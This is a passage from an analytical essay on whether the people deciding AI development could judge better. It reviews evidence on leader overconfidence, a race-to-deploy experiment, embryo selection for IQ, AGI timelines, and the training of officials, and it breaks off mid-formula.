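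A survey measures quick intuition, but officials put more work into real decisions. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident in 1,514 forecasts they made about the Middle East as part of their job. A decision to release a model after weeks of testing probably resembles the analysts' work more than the survey. A chief executive who gets a call at night about an AI agent breaking into another company has to rely more on intuition.

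Elected politicians have similar weaknesses. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as the citizens. In a problem about whether to extend a small loan programme, politicians were more inclined than citizens to continue a policy because of what it had already cost, even though continuing could not recover that money.

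Expert advisers and the threat of punishment by voters don't seem to protect politicians from these errors, according to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*. The article also describes Dan Butler and Adam Dynes's finding that American state and local politicians discount the opinions of constituents who disagree with them. An executive with both habits would be reluctant to abandon a model that had cost a billion dollars to train, and quick to discount the opinions of staff who advised abandoning it.

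No one has given these tests to a comparable group of AI researchers. Scientists may be better at judging uncertainty in their own field, where experiments regularly prove them wrong, but that skill might not help them judge what a rival company or a foreign government will do.

### Whether a better manager gets a better result

Showing that people in charge make errors is easier than showing that someone better would change the outcome. *Novel way to measure leadership skills via causal inference (and AI)?* (Stehlík 2025) describes an experiment by Ben Weidmann and colleagues to test whether better managers change outcomes. They put each manager in charge of several randomly chosen teams in turn, and predicted each team's score from the individual skills of the manager and the other members. A good manager is one whose teams consistently beat the prediction.

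Suppose Maya leads three teams with predicted scores of 50, 60 and 55 on a set of puzzles, and they score 56, 64 and 60. Her teams beat their predictions by 6, 4 and 5 points, or 5 points on average, which is her estimated effect. She can't get credit for having clever teammates, because the predictions already include their skills. Averaging over several teams also reduces the effect of luck.

*How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann et al., 2024) found that good managers had roughly twice as much effect on a team's performance as good workers did. Managers did better if they had high fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) and were good at economic decisions, such as dividing limited resources. Age, gender and ethnicity didn't predict success.

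The experiment is more direct evidence than most that the ability of people in charge matters, because managers were assigned to teams at random. In the Swedish data, test scores hardly predicted what chief executives did, but two differences may explain the apparent conflict. Weidmann's managers hadn't been selected through decades of promotion, so they probably differed more in ability than chief executives do. They also controlled most of what affected the result, while a company's profits depend on interest rates, competitors and much else that its chief executive doesn't control.

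The comparison with good workers doesn't apply to elite researchers, because a researcher who discovers a better safety method can help every company that adopts it, while a good worker on a puzzle team adds some correct answers.

People who wanted to be in charge did worse than people the experimenters picked at random, partly because the volunteers overestimated their social skills. People who run frontier AI companies also wanted to be in charge. Unlike the volunteers, they have to impress investors and colleagues for years, which may weed out some of the overconfident ones, though the officials in Friedman's study had been through a long selection process too.

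A follow-up experiment replaced the human team members with AI agents. Each leader did six puzzles with people and six with agents, with some starting with people and others with agents. Leaders who did well with people usually did well with agents (the correlation was 0.81). Using agents in place of people would make it much cheaper to test candidates for senior jobs. The result also suggests that as researchers spend more time directing agents, some of the skills of a good manager will become skills of a good researcher.

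### Choosing between speed and safety

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied what people do when they have a rival, which Weidmann's managers did not. The two researchers paired people online, told each to imagine running a technology company, and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps.

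Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. If both players chose safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and every round from then on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

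The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Players who tied also faced this risk, but losers did not.

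These rules imply the following expected earnings, in points, for a race of nine rounds, which is the average length the rules produce:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
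| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Two players who trust each other can earn 59 points each without risk. But either can choose the unsafe option once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize, with at most a 10 percent chance of losing it. So a player who would rather be safe has good reason to worry about what the other will do.

The analysis covered 338 players. They chose unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Players were no safer at 90 percent than at 60, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. Contrary to their expectations, a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between six gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

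The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe. The odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

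The person may matter as well as the situation. People who chose unsafe in the first round, before they had seen what their rival did, were somewhat more likely to choose it later. That may reflect a lasting personal difference that the gambles didn't measure. Most of the variation in players' choices remained unexplained even after accounting for the rival's behaviour, the state of the race and the player's background. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have chosen without one.

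Copying a rival could also encourage caution. If executives respond to each other as these players seemed to, one who visibly slows down makes others more likely to slow down too, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for from his "Race to the Top". But going first is risky. In the table, a player who stays safe against a rival who never does ends up with 5 points.

### Playing heads of state

*Intelligence Rising* is a more elaborate game, in which participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies and a facilitator decides what happens as AI advances. They can negotiate, spy on each other and change their plans. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons from 43 games played over four years. AI races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but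 had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity was important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

People in the online experiment couldn't talk to each other, so they couldn't agree to be safe. *Intelligence Rising* suggests that people who can talk will often try to make a deal, which leaves more room for an individual's negotiating skill to matter. But this evidence comes from the impressions of facilitators, who also helped decide how each game developed. Nobody has randomly assigned good and bad negotiators to the same crisis and compared the outcomes.

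Players in either kind of game may behave very differently from the heads of real companies. The online players had an average age of 28, and almost half were South African. They took part in a 20-minute study for a prize of £2. They would never meet their rivals and had no board to answer to or reputation to protect. An AI executive has months to think, a staff to consult and a good idea of how the other executives tend to behave.

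The risks were also different, because a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. A selfish executive might therefore take more risks than the players did, and one who cares about the public might take fewer. The people who run AI companies are unusually competitive and have already won many contests, so they may react differently from volunteers when they fall behind.

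These differences make the percentages a poor guide to what executives would do, but results from volunteers are still useful. The officials Friedman studied were about as overconfident as people recruited online, and the politicians Sheffer and colleagues tested were no better than citizens at avoiding common errors. If heads of AI companies are similar, experience alone won't stop them from copying a reckless rival.

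### Where people think power and responsibility lie

Another approach is to ask decision-makers directly how much they can change. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) used questionnaires to ask them what means they had to influence institutions and how far other people could use such means on them. Its list of 13 possible "levers" includes regulators and much less formal levers, such as norms, personal relationships, status and events that bring a field together.

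Asking about influence in both directions is useful because an executive may have authority over staff and still feel unable to resist investors. But people can be wrong about their own power. An executive who wants to avoid blame may exaggerate the pressure from competitors, and an official who wants to seem important may understate outside pressure. The study ends with hypotheses for others to test, and answers like these can't support much more than that.

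For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 272 outside experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. The experts considered 24 risks and gave the most responsibility for addressing them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable.

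Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a mixture of who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An organisation can therefore get a high rating because the experts think it has a duty to act, even if they doubt it could achieve much. The developer category includes both the executive who approves a model's release and the researchers who built it, so the ratings don't show which of them the experts would hold responsible.

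## Whether a more able generation can arrive in time

The people who will make the important decisions about AI over the next few years are already adults. Younger people will eventually replace them, but the ability of the population changes slowly. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In some countries, including Norway and Denmark, scores later began to fall. Even at the old rate, people born in 2028 would score only about six points higher than people born in 2008, and part of that gain might come from familiarity with tests.

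A faster change would require new technology. One method of raising the ability of future children is already on sale.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Embryo selection adds a genetic test. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny association with IQ, and a "polygenic score" combines these associations into a prediction. Parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score. Nobody edits any DNA, so parents can only choose from the embryos they have.

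The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly:

expected gain = M × r × 15 ÷ √2

M is how many standard deviations above the average the highest of n randomly drawn scores is expected to be. For ten embryos, M is 1.54. The correlation between the score and IQ is r, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides by √2 because the embryos have the same parents. As the geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, genetic variance among siblings is half of what it is in the population, so the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2.

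With a weak predictor (r = 0.2), selecting the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 0.2 × 10.6 = 3.3 IQ points. With a strong one (r = 0.44), it gains 7.2 points. Even selecting from 1,000 embryos with the strong predictor would gain only about 15 points, twice as much as selecting from ten. Gusev considers even ten healthy embryos optimistic.

To be useful for choosing between siblings, a genetic score has to correlate with test results because of the genes themselves. Children with high genetic scores also tend to grow up in homes that help them do well on tests, which makes the scores look more accurate when researchers compare children from different families. Siblings would grow up in the same home, so that extra accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them.

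Predictions of the gain have changed as the scores have improved. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) called the gain "limited and uncertain" in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. The independent writer Gwern Branwen calculated an upper limit from 2016–2017 data in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. The two highest figures for scores that parents can buy come from the companies that sell them.

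| Who made the estimate | Average gain in IQ points | What it describes | Sells the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | about 2.5 | Scores available in 2019 | No |
| Gusev | about 6 | The most he thinks a standard score could achieve with ten embryos | No |
| Branwen | 9 | Upper limit with ten embryos | No |
| Nucleus Genomics | 7.2 | Its own 2026 score with ten embryos | Yes |
| Herasight | 6 to 9 | Its own score | Yes |

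Herasight's figure is the one it claimed at launch, as reported in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus advertises a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. That is the gap between the highest and the lowest, so parents who would otherwise have taken an embryo at random should expect to gain about half as much.

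The smaller number is consistent with the company's other claims. Nucleus says its score explains about 19 percent of the variation in ability among siblings, a correlation of 0.44, for which the formula gives 7.2 points. But nobody has tested the prediction on children born after this kind of selection. The company evaluated its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from a British research database, and such scores are usually less accurate for people of other ancestries.

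With a modest average gain, the result for any one child also depends a lot on chance. If the strong predictor works as the formula assumes, a selected child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without selection. Karavani and colleagues tested the same idea for height in 28 large families, and the child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only seven, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

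This distinction between averages and individuals was central to a dispute over Nucleus's advertising. In September 2026 an industry watchdog, the National Advertising Division, found that the company had overstated how accurately it could predict IQ and other traits, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. It was still offering intelligence predictions in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

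Doctors and governments may limit how many people use the tests. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that screening embryos with polygenic scores isn't ready for clinical use, even for disease. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), its ethics committee opposes any use of the scores to choose nonmedical traits. Live Science (2026) reports that the UK, Germany and France have banned polygenic selection, though with loopholes.

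### What selection would do to a generation

If parents used embryo selection for 1 percent of births and each of those children gained six points, the generation's average IQ would rise by 0.06 points. The 1 percent figure is generous, because most parents don't use IVF and many who do would not select for intelligence.

A small rise in the average can matter more at the extremes, where elite researchers probably come from. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and about 0.135 percent of people exceed it. For the selected children, who now average 106, the proportion is 0.466 percent, more than three times as high. But they are only 1 percent of the generation, so the overall proportion becomes:

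0.99 × 0.135% + 0.01 × 0.466% = 0.138%

In a country with a million births a year, that is 33 more people above 145 than the 1,350 there would have been anyway.

The number would be larger if unusually able parents were more likely to use the technology. If the selected children would have averaged 110 without selection, the same six points would lift about 168 more of them above 145. That might be noticeable in a small research field, but it would hardly change the distribution across the population. Sweden alone had more than 60,000 men who outscored the typical large-company chief executive in the military's data, so a few hundred extra candidates would do little to change who ends up in charge.

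If a much stronger technology raised the IQs of 1 percent of children by 50 points, about 7,600 of the children born in the country each year would have IQs above 145, nearly six times as many as before. People who want to raise human intelligence to reduce the danger from AI therefore mostly hope for something more powerful than choosing among ten embryos.

### When the children would be old enough

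A couple who choose an embryo now could have a child by 2028. That child would be 25 in 2053, about the age at which a gifted scientist might start doing important work. Decision-makers tend to be older. Heads of large companies are often about 55, and the child would reach that age in 2083.

Some AI companies have younger leaders, such as Sam Altman, who is 41, and Dario Amodei, who is 43. Political leaders can be much older, as Xi Jinping is 73 and Donald Trump is 80. US presidents must be at least 35, so a child born in 2028 couldn't be elected president until 2064. A more able generation would therefore change research at least a decade before its members held most of the jobs that involve funding, releasing and regulating AI.

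AI timelines from 2026 differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. One AI Futures Project model gives a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence, which the TasteVal results might move to late 2028. At either date, a child born in 2028 would be a toddler at most.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment before turning to ways of raising human intelligence, thinks there may be much more time. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he assumes a substantial chance both that AGI will arrive within ten years and that it won't arrive for many decades. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification and "X-risk" for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad.) By AGI he means a system that would probably take over the world soon after someone built it, which is a higher bar than transformative AI. A commenter on the post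 expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that, which would put superintelligence between about 2032 and 2056.

Benson-Tilsen explains why he doubts short timelines in an *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon for his work to matter. Current AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn, and he thinks they got most of their abilities by imitating what people had already written. He also expects AI to speed up programming more than the conceptual research he thinks AGI still requires. The argument about imitation has become harder to defend, because AI systems have now solved several famous open problems in mathematics that had no human solution to copy. But someone who finds his reasons weak can still leave some chance that AGI is 30 or 40 years away.

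The table shows how much that uncertainty matters. It assumes that advanced AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. At 10 percent a year, it is more likely than not to arrive within seven years. At 5 percent, that becomes 14 years, and at 2 percent, about 34.

| Age of a child born in 2028 | Year | Still no advanced AI, at 2% a year | At 5% a year | At 10% a year |
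|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, starting a research career | 2053 | 58% | 25% | 6% |
| 41, Altman's age now | 2069 | 42% | 11% | 1% |
| 55, common for heads of large companies | 2083 | 32% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 80, Trump's age now | 2108 | 19% | 1% | almost 0% |

If advanced AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, children born in 2028 have a one in four chance of starting research before it arrives, but only a one in 20 chance of reaching the usual age of a chief executive before then. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 2 percent could reasonably think that a more able generation of both researchers and executives might come in time.

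### The case for starting anyway

Benson-Tilsen concedes that his preferred approach would be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. He still wants people to work on it because AGI might take longer.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that AGI arrives, and that it will be disastrous unless a more able generation has already found a way to prevent that. Without extra effort, that generation would be ready in 50 years. With extra effort, it would be ready in 40. The effort makes the difference only if AGI would have arrived between year 40 and year 50:

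- The chance that AGI hasn't arrived after 40 years is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.48 percent.
- The chance that it hasn't arrived after 50 years is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.52 percent.
- The difference, 0.96 percent, is the chance that it arrives in between.

Bringing the rescue forward by ten years therefore lowers the risk of disaster by almost one percentage point, even though AGI will probably arrive long before either date. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, the benefit is about five percentage points. In Gan's model, one very cautious company could lower the risk by seven points.

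The argument doesn't require the yearly chance of AGI to stay the same. Suppose it is 20 percent for the next ten years, because current methods might lead straight to AGI, and 3 percent afterwards, because those methods will have failed. Moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 then raises the chance that it comes in time by about 1.1 percentage points. The benefit depends on how likely AGI is to arrive late, and someone can be very worried about the next decade and still think a late arrival is possible.

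The calculation also assumes that AGI would always be disastrous without the more able generation, and that this generation would always prevent the disaster. Neither is certain. If AGI arriving in those years would be disastrous half the time, and the more able generation would prevent half of those disasters, the benefit falls to a quarter of its size, or 0.24 percentage points at a 10 percent yearly chance and 1.3 points at 5 percent. It falls further if extra money and effort can't save ten years. Even a quarter of a percentage point would be valuable if the disaster is human extinction, so the argument remains worth taking seriously.

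The timing is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to produce better leaders. Year 40 is 2066, so people who are 25 by then must be born by 2041, which leaves about 15 years to develop a technology powerful enough to matter. People who are 55 by then must have been born by 2011. The example can therefore work for researchers, but it is already too late for executives and officials of the usual age unless the technology also works on adults.

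Benson-Tilsen supports a pause in AI development, which would give everyone more time, but asks what people would do during it. He compares a pause to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which helps for a while but doesn't repair the hull. By his reasoning, if a more able generation is the only lasting solution, having it ready a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer.

The pause would have to last decades for a more able generation to grow up. Even the treaty in *AI 2040* delays superintelligence only until 2040, when a child born in 2028 would be 12, and hidden chips would make the delay hard to extend much further. The plan relies on AI systems to do the difficult safety research during the delay. Those systems would be available decades before a new generation of people, but the humans in charge would have to know whether to trust them, which is part of the problem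 the systems are supposed to solve.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that so few people work on raising human intelligence that one more person could make an unusual difference. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third person trying to speed up his field. That is a good reason for a biologist to consider joining the field. It is a weaker argument for an AI safety researcher whose skills are useful now, because joining a small field doesn't help much if its results arrive too late.

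### Larger gains and faster methods

Benson-Tilsen aims for far more than a gain of seven points. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he writes that making AGI safe will probably require many people seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would be that able by chance.

He thinks germline engineering, which changes the genes a child is born with, is the method that will work. One version would edit many variants in stem cells. Another would repeat embryo selection in a laboratory without waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would make cells go through the division that normally produces eggs and sperm, keep those with the best polygenic scores, combine them and start again. He estimates that this could raise a score by ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if scientists can get the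 cells to divide this way.

A score that explains a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ has a correlation with it of about one-third. A gain of ten standard deviations on the score would then raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The gain would be about 33 points with the weaker score Gusev discusses, which explains 4.9 percent, and about 65 with Nucleus's figure of 19 percent. All of these estimates depend on the relationship between genes and IQ staying linear far beyond the range scientists have measured in people, so they are much less reliable than the estimates for ten embryos.

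The most important missing step is making a cell that can develop into a healthy child. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and scientists don't yet know how to reproduce all of those marks in a laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom also thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow much larger changes. Herasight is interested in the technique because it would give parents more embryos to choose from, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Jonathan Anomaly, speaking for the company, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". (Herasight sells embryo selection, so it has no reason to be optimistic about a competing technology.)

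People who follow the field disagree about how long this will take. One reply to *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that about $200 million to $1 billion could make very large gains technically possible within 5 or 10 years, though the children would still have to grow up. The commenter who expected superintelligence by 2056 guessed 50 years, because he thought doctors would want to see one slightly modified generation reach adulthood safely before trying anything bolder.

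An intervention that worked on adults would avoid the wait. A chief executive could in principle receive it this year and use it next year, so it is the only kind of biological enhancement that could improve decision-makers soon. Benson-Tilsen reviews several candidates and doubts that any will be ready faster than germline engineering:

| Method | How it might raise intelligence | Main difficulties |
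|---|---|---|
| Gene editing in the adult brain | Gives existing brain cells variants associated with higher IQ | Hard to reach enough cells, editing can damage DNA, and many of the genes have already done their work |
| Brain implants | Connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, through electrodes | Current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections and a large effect probably needs over a million; electrodes kill neurons |
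| Neural transplants | Add more than 100 million neurons grown in a laboratory | Risky surgery, poor-quality neurons, and no guarantee that they would connect usefully |
| Signalling molecules | Reactivate some of a child's capacity to learn | Unknown side effects, and the adult brain may have lost the necessary connections for good |
| Brain emulation | Runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, where programmers can speed it up | Scientists know little about the slower processes in neurons, and partial success could produce dangerous AI |

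His optimistic upper limit for adult gene editing is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. But nobody has shown even a small lasting gain from any of these methods. He dismisses drugs, brain training and better sleep as too weak to produce the geniuses he wants.

Benson-Tilsen is pessimistic about enhancing adults mainly because feedback is slow. Geneticists can compare the DNA and test scores of people who are already alive, without running new experiments. Researchers who try something new on an adult brain may wait a year to learn whether it helped one volunteer, who may have improved just by practising the test. If it failed, they may need several more years to build the next version. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because it could run many of these experiments at once, but no such project exists.

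### Whether higher intelligence would help

This would matter less if people lack something other than intelligence. In his 2013 post on raising human intelligence, Luke Muehlhauser doubted that only people with IQs above 200 could make advanced AI safe. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could probably do it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing anyone. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality or philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either kept improving with IQ above about 140.

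The national security officials in Friedman's study were overconfident, which gives some support to Muehlhauser's worry that able people can lack judgement. But Friedman didn't measure IQ, so the study doesn't show what happens above an IQ of 140. One reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that greater intelligence might still make a team less likely to think its AI was safe when it wasn't. Avoiding that mistake could matter more than finishing sooner, because the technology may allow only one attempt.

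Muehlhauser's larger concern was that a successful method would spread widely and speed up science in general, including AI research. He leaned towards thinking that the world would have a better chance of making AI safe if science and the economy grew more slowly. He thought it would be very hard to restrict the method to safety researchers.

Benson-Tilsen answers this worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), starting with a thought experiment called the reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so a higher level is probably safer.

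He argues that the world is short of ideas, because nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe or how to keep anyone from building it for a century, and that good ideas require ability. A dangerous AI is also easier to build than a safe one, so more understanding should help safety more. He thinks abler heads of research would be quicker to see the danger in their own work, much as someone who understands exponential growth takes a new epidemic seriously after the first thousand cases.

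The last reason depends on people being free to act on what they see. Greater ability might help Miller's racing generals negotiate a way out, but it wouldn't remove their incentive to race.

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to collect the strongest arguments against his own position, some of which he says give him real pause. Many very able people already choose AI capability research because the problems are interesting and the pay is excellent. Capability researchers can test thousands of ideas in parallel and combine the ones that work. He thinks safety researchers make less use of extra ability because their problems are more philosophical and each step depends more on the one before. Regulation may benefit least, since much of it consists of explaining the danger to officials and waiting for them to agree on a response.

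Speeding up both kinds of research equally wouldn't be enough. Suppose that at the present pace AGI is 15 years away and the research needed to make it safe will take 20. If abler people double the speed of both, AGI arrives in seven and a half years and the safety research takes ten. The safety research still finishes after AGI arrives, and governments have half as long to prepare. For safety research to finish in time, abler people would have to speed it up by at least a third more than they speed up capability research.

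Muehlhauser's doubt about rationality also came up in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's post. A commenter estimated that millions of people have IQs above 145 and noted that almost none of them work on the risk of human extinction from AI, even though the risk is now well known. He concluded that intelligence may have surprisingly little to do with "strategic competence", the skill of recognising the most important problem and responding sensibly. This pattern is suggestive, but some of those people may have considered the risk and disagreed, and others may have seen no useful way to contribute.

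Benson-Tilsen proposes making the technology available to as many people as possible, so that some of them will have wisdom and persistence as well as high intelligence. If one in 200 people with an IQ above 145 also has the judgement the problem requires, a country with a million births a year now produces about seven people with both annually. If 1 percent of its children gained 50 IQ points, it would produce about 38, along with roughly 6,300 more people than now who had the ability but lacked the judgement.

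## Whether adults already in or near power can decide better

A child born in 2028 won't be an adult until 2046. Decisions about AI could improve much sooner, because so few people make them. One advocate thought political will depended on the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people. If 1,000 decision-makers each gained the equivalent of 15 IQ points, their decisions might be much better, even though the average for the world's eight billion people would rise by only about two millionths of a point.

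Decision-makers could take training or get advice from AI systems, or voters and boards could replace them with people who have better judgement. Any of these could happen within a few years.

### What an hour of training can do

The best evidence on training comes from forecasting tournaments. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored them between 2011 and 2015, and university teams competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The winning team, which included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

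The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. For example, someone predicting whether a prime minister will lose office within three months might first work out how often prime ministers lose office in any three-month period, then adjust for a recent scandal.

Some volunteers worked alone and others in online teams. After the first year, the project put 60 of its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into special teams. The table gives average scores for forecasts that people made in the second year, about halfway through the time a question was open. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues count the error on both possible answers, so the same forecast scores twice as high on their scale as on Friedman's, and always answering 50 percent to a yes-or-no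 question would score 0.50.

| Forecasters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone, without training | 0.39 |
| Alone, with training | 0.36 |
| In a team, without training | 0.32 |
| In a team, with training | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

Training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8 percent. The improvement ranged from 6 to 12 percent across the four yearly tournaments, and trained volunteers were still more accurate than untrained ones at the end of each season, eight or nine months after the training. The project revised the training every year, so there is little evidence about whether one session would still help after several years. People who had competed in an earlier season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

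Working in a team helped more than training did. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasons. A chief executive could immediately ask a group of advisers to do the same.

The volunteers weren't officials, though. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they needed at least a bachelor's degree, were 36 on average, and were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The questions they were given also had clear answers, usually within a few months. An executive deciding whether to let AI agents run the company's research can't look up how often that has gone badly.

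### Training officials

Some trials have used real officials. In one, Friedman's two-minute briefing improved the scores of a group that included many officers at about the rank of colonel. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that about 91 percent of the improvement came from greater caution. The officials became less sure of their answers but only slightly better at telling true statements from false ones. That helps overconfident people, but the same briefing might have lowered the scores of the underconfident Canadian analysts.

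A longer programme in Pakistan changed what officials did with evidence. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with "deputy ministers", who were new recruits at a training academy despite their title. A lottery gave each recruit either a textbook on telling cause from coincidence or a self-help book. The recruits then watched lectures by their book's author, wrote essays and discussed how to use the ideas at work.

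Four to six months later, those who had studied the textbook scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular exams on research methods and public policy. Mehmood and colleagues also asked the recruits to choose between treating schoolchildren for worms and building school computer labs, and then showed them a randomised trial in which deworming had raised later earnings. The share of the textbook group choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. Recruits who had read the self-help book didn't become more likely to choose deworming.

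The exam results are good evidence that the recruits learned something lasting. The deworming choice is harder to interpret because it took place within the experiment, and following one trial isn't always wise. But it suggests that training can make officials more willing to change their minds, which AI policy will probably require often.

Training can also change values. In *Altruism in governance* (2024), the same three economists report that teaching junior deputy ministers about the usefulness of empathy raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank requested donations of their own blood type.

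None of these trials trained serving cabinet ministers or the heads of large companies. Even if such people agreed to take part, there would be too few for an ordinary trial. To detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations reliably, researchers would need about 175 people with training and 175 without, but the world has perhaps a dozen frontier AI companies.

### More education, or a pill

General education raises IQ much less in adults than in children. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* summarises a large meta-analysis, which found that an extra year of education adds roughly one to five IQ points. The gains were largest for young children and averaged 1.2 points for a year of higher education.

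Even 1.2 points may be an overestimate. People who score well as children tend to stay in education longer, so researchers have to subtract that early advantage. Childhood tests measure it imperfectly, so some of it is still counted as a benefit of university. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this and for a crude adult test, and estimated the gain at 0.4 points a year. At that rate, two years of study would raise a chief executive's IQ by less than one point, though it might teach them a lot about AI.

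Stimulant drugs could in principle work the same day, but they seem to increase effort more than they improve judgement. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults a placebo or one of three drugs in separate sessions. Participants had to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs, they generally spent longer and moved more items in and out, but each move added less value and the final knapsacks were worth slightly less. People who gained more than average from each move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on a drug.

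Other studies are a little more favorable to modafinil, one of the three drugs. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* found that it helped healthy volunteers with the hardest stages of memory and problem-solving tests. According to the review *Pills or Push-Ups?*, it also improves attention in people who haven't slept, but seems to help weak performers more than strong ones and may impair flexible thinking. It might therefore help an exhausted official during an all-night crisis, but a rested and able one might think worse and could easily mistake the extra effort for better thinking.

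### Choosing different people

Selection can improve decisions even if nobody's judgement improves. Suppose a board wants a chief executive with good judgement and chooses the candidate with the best interview score. The average gain over choosing at random, in standard deviations of judgement, is:

expected gain = M × r

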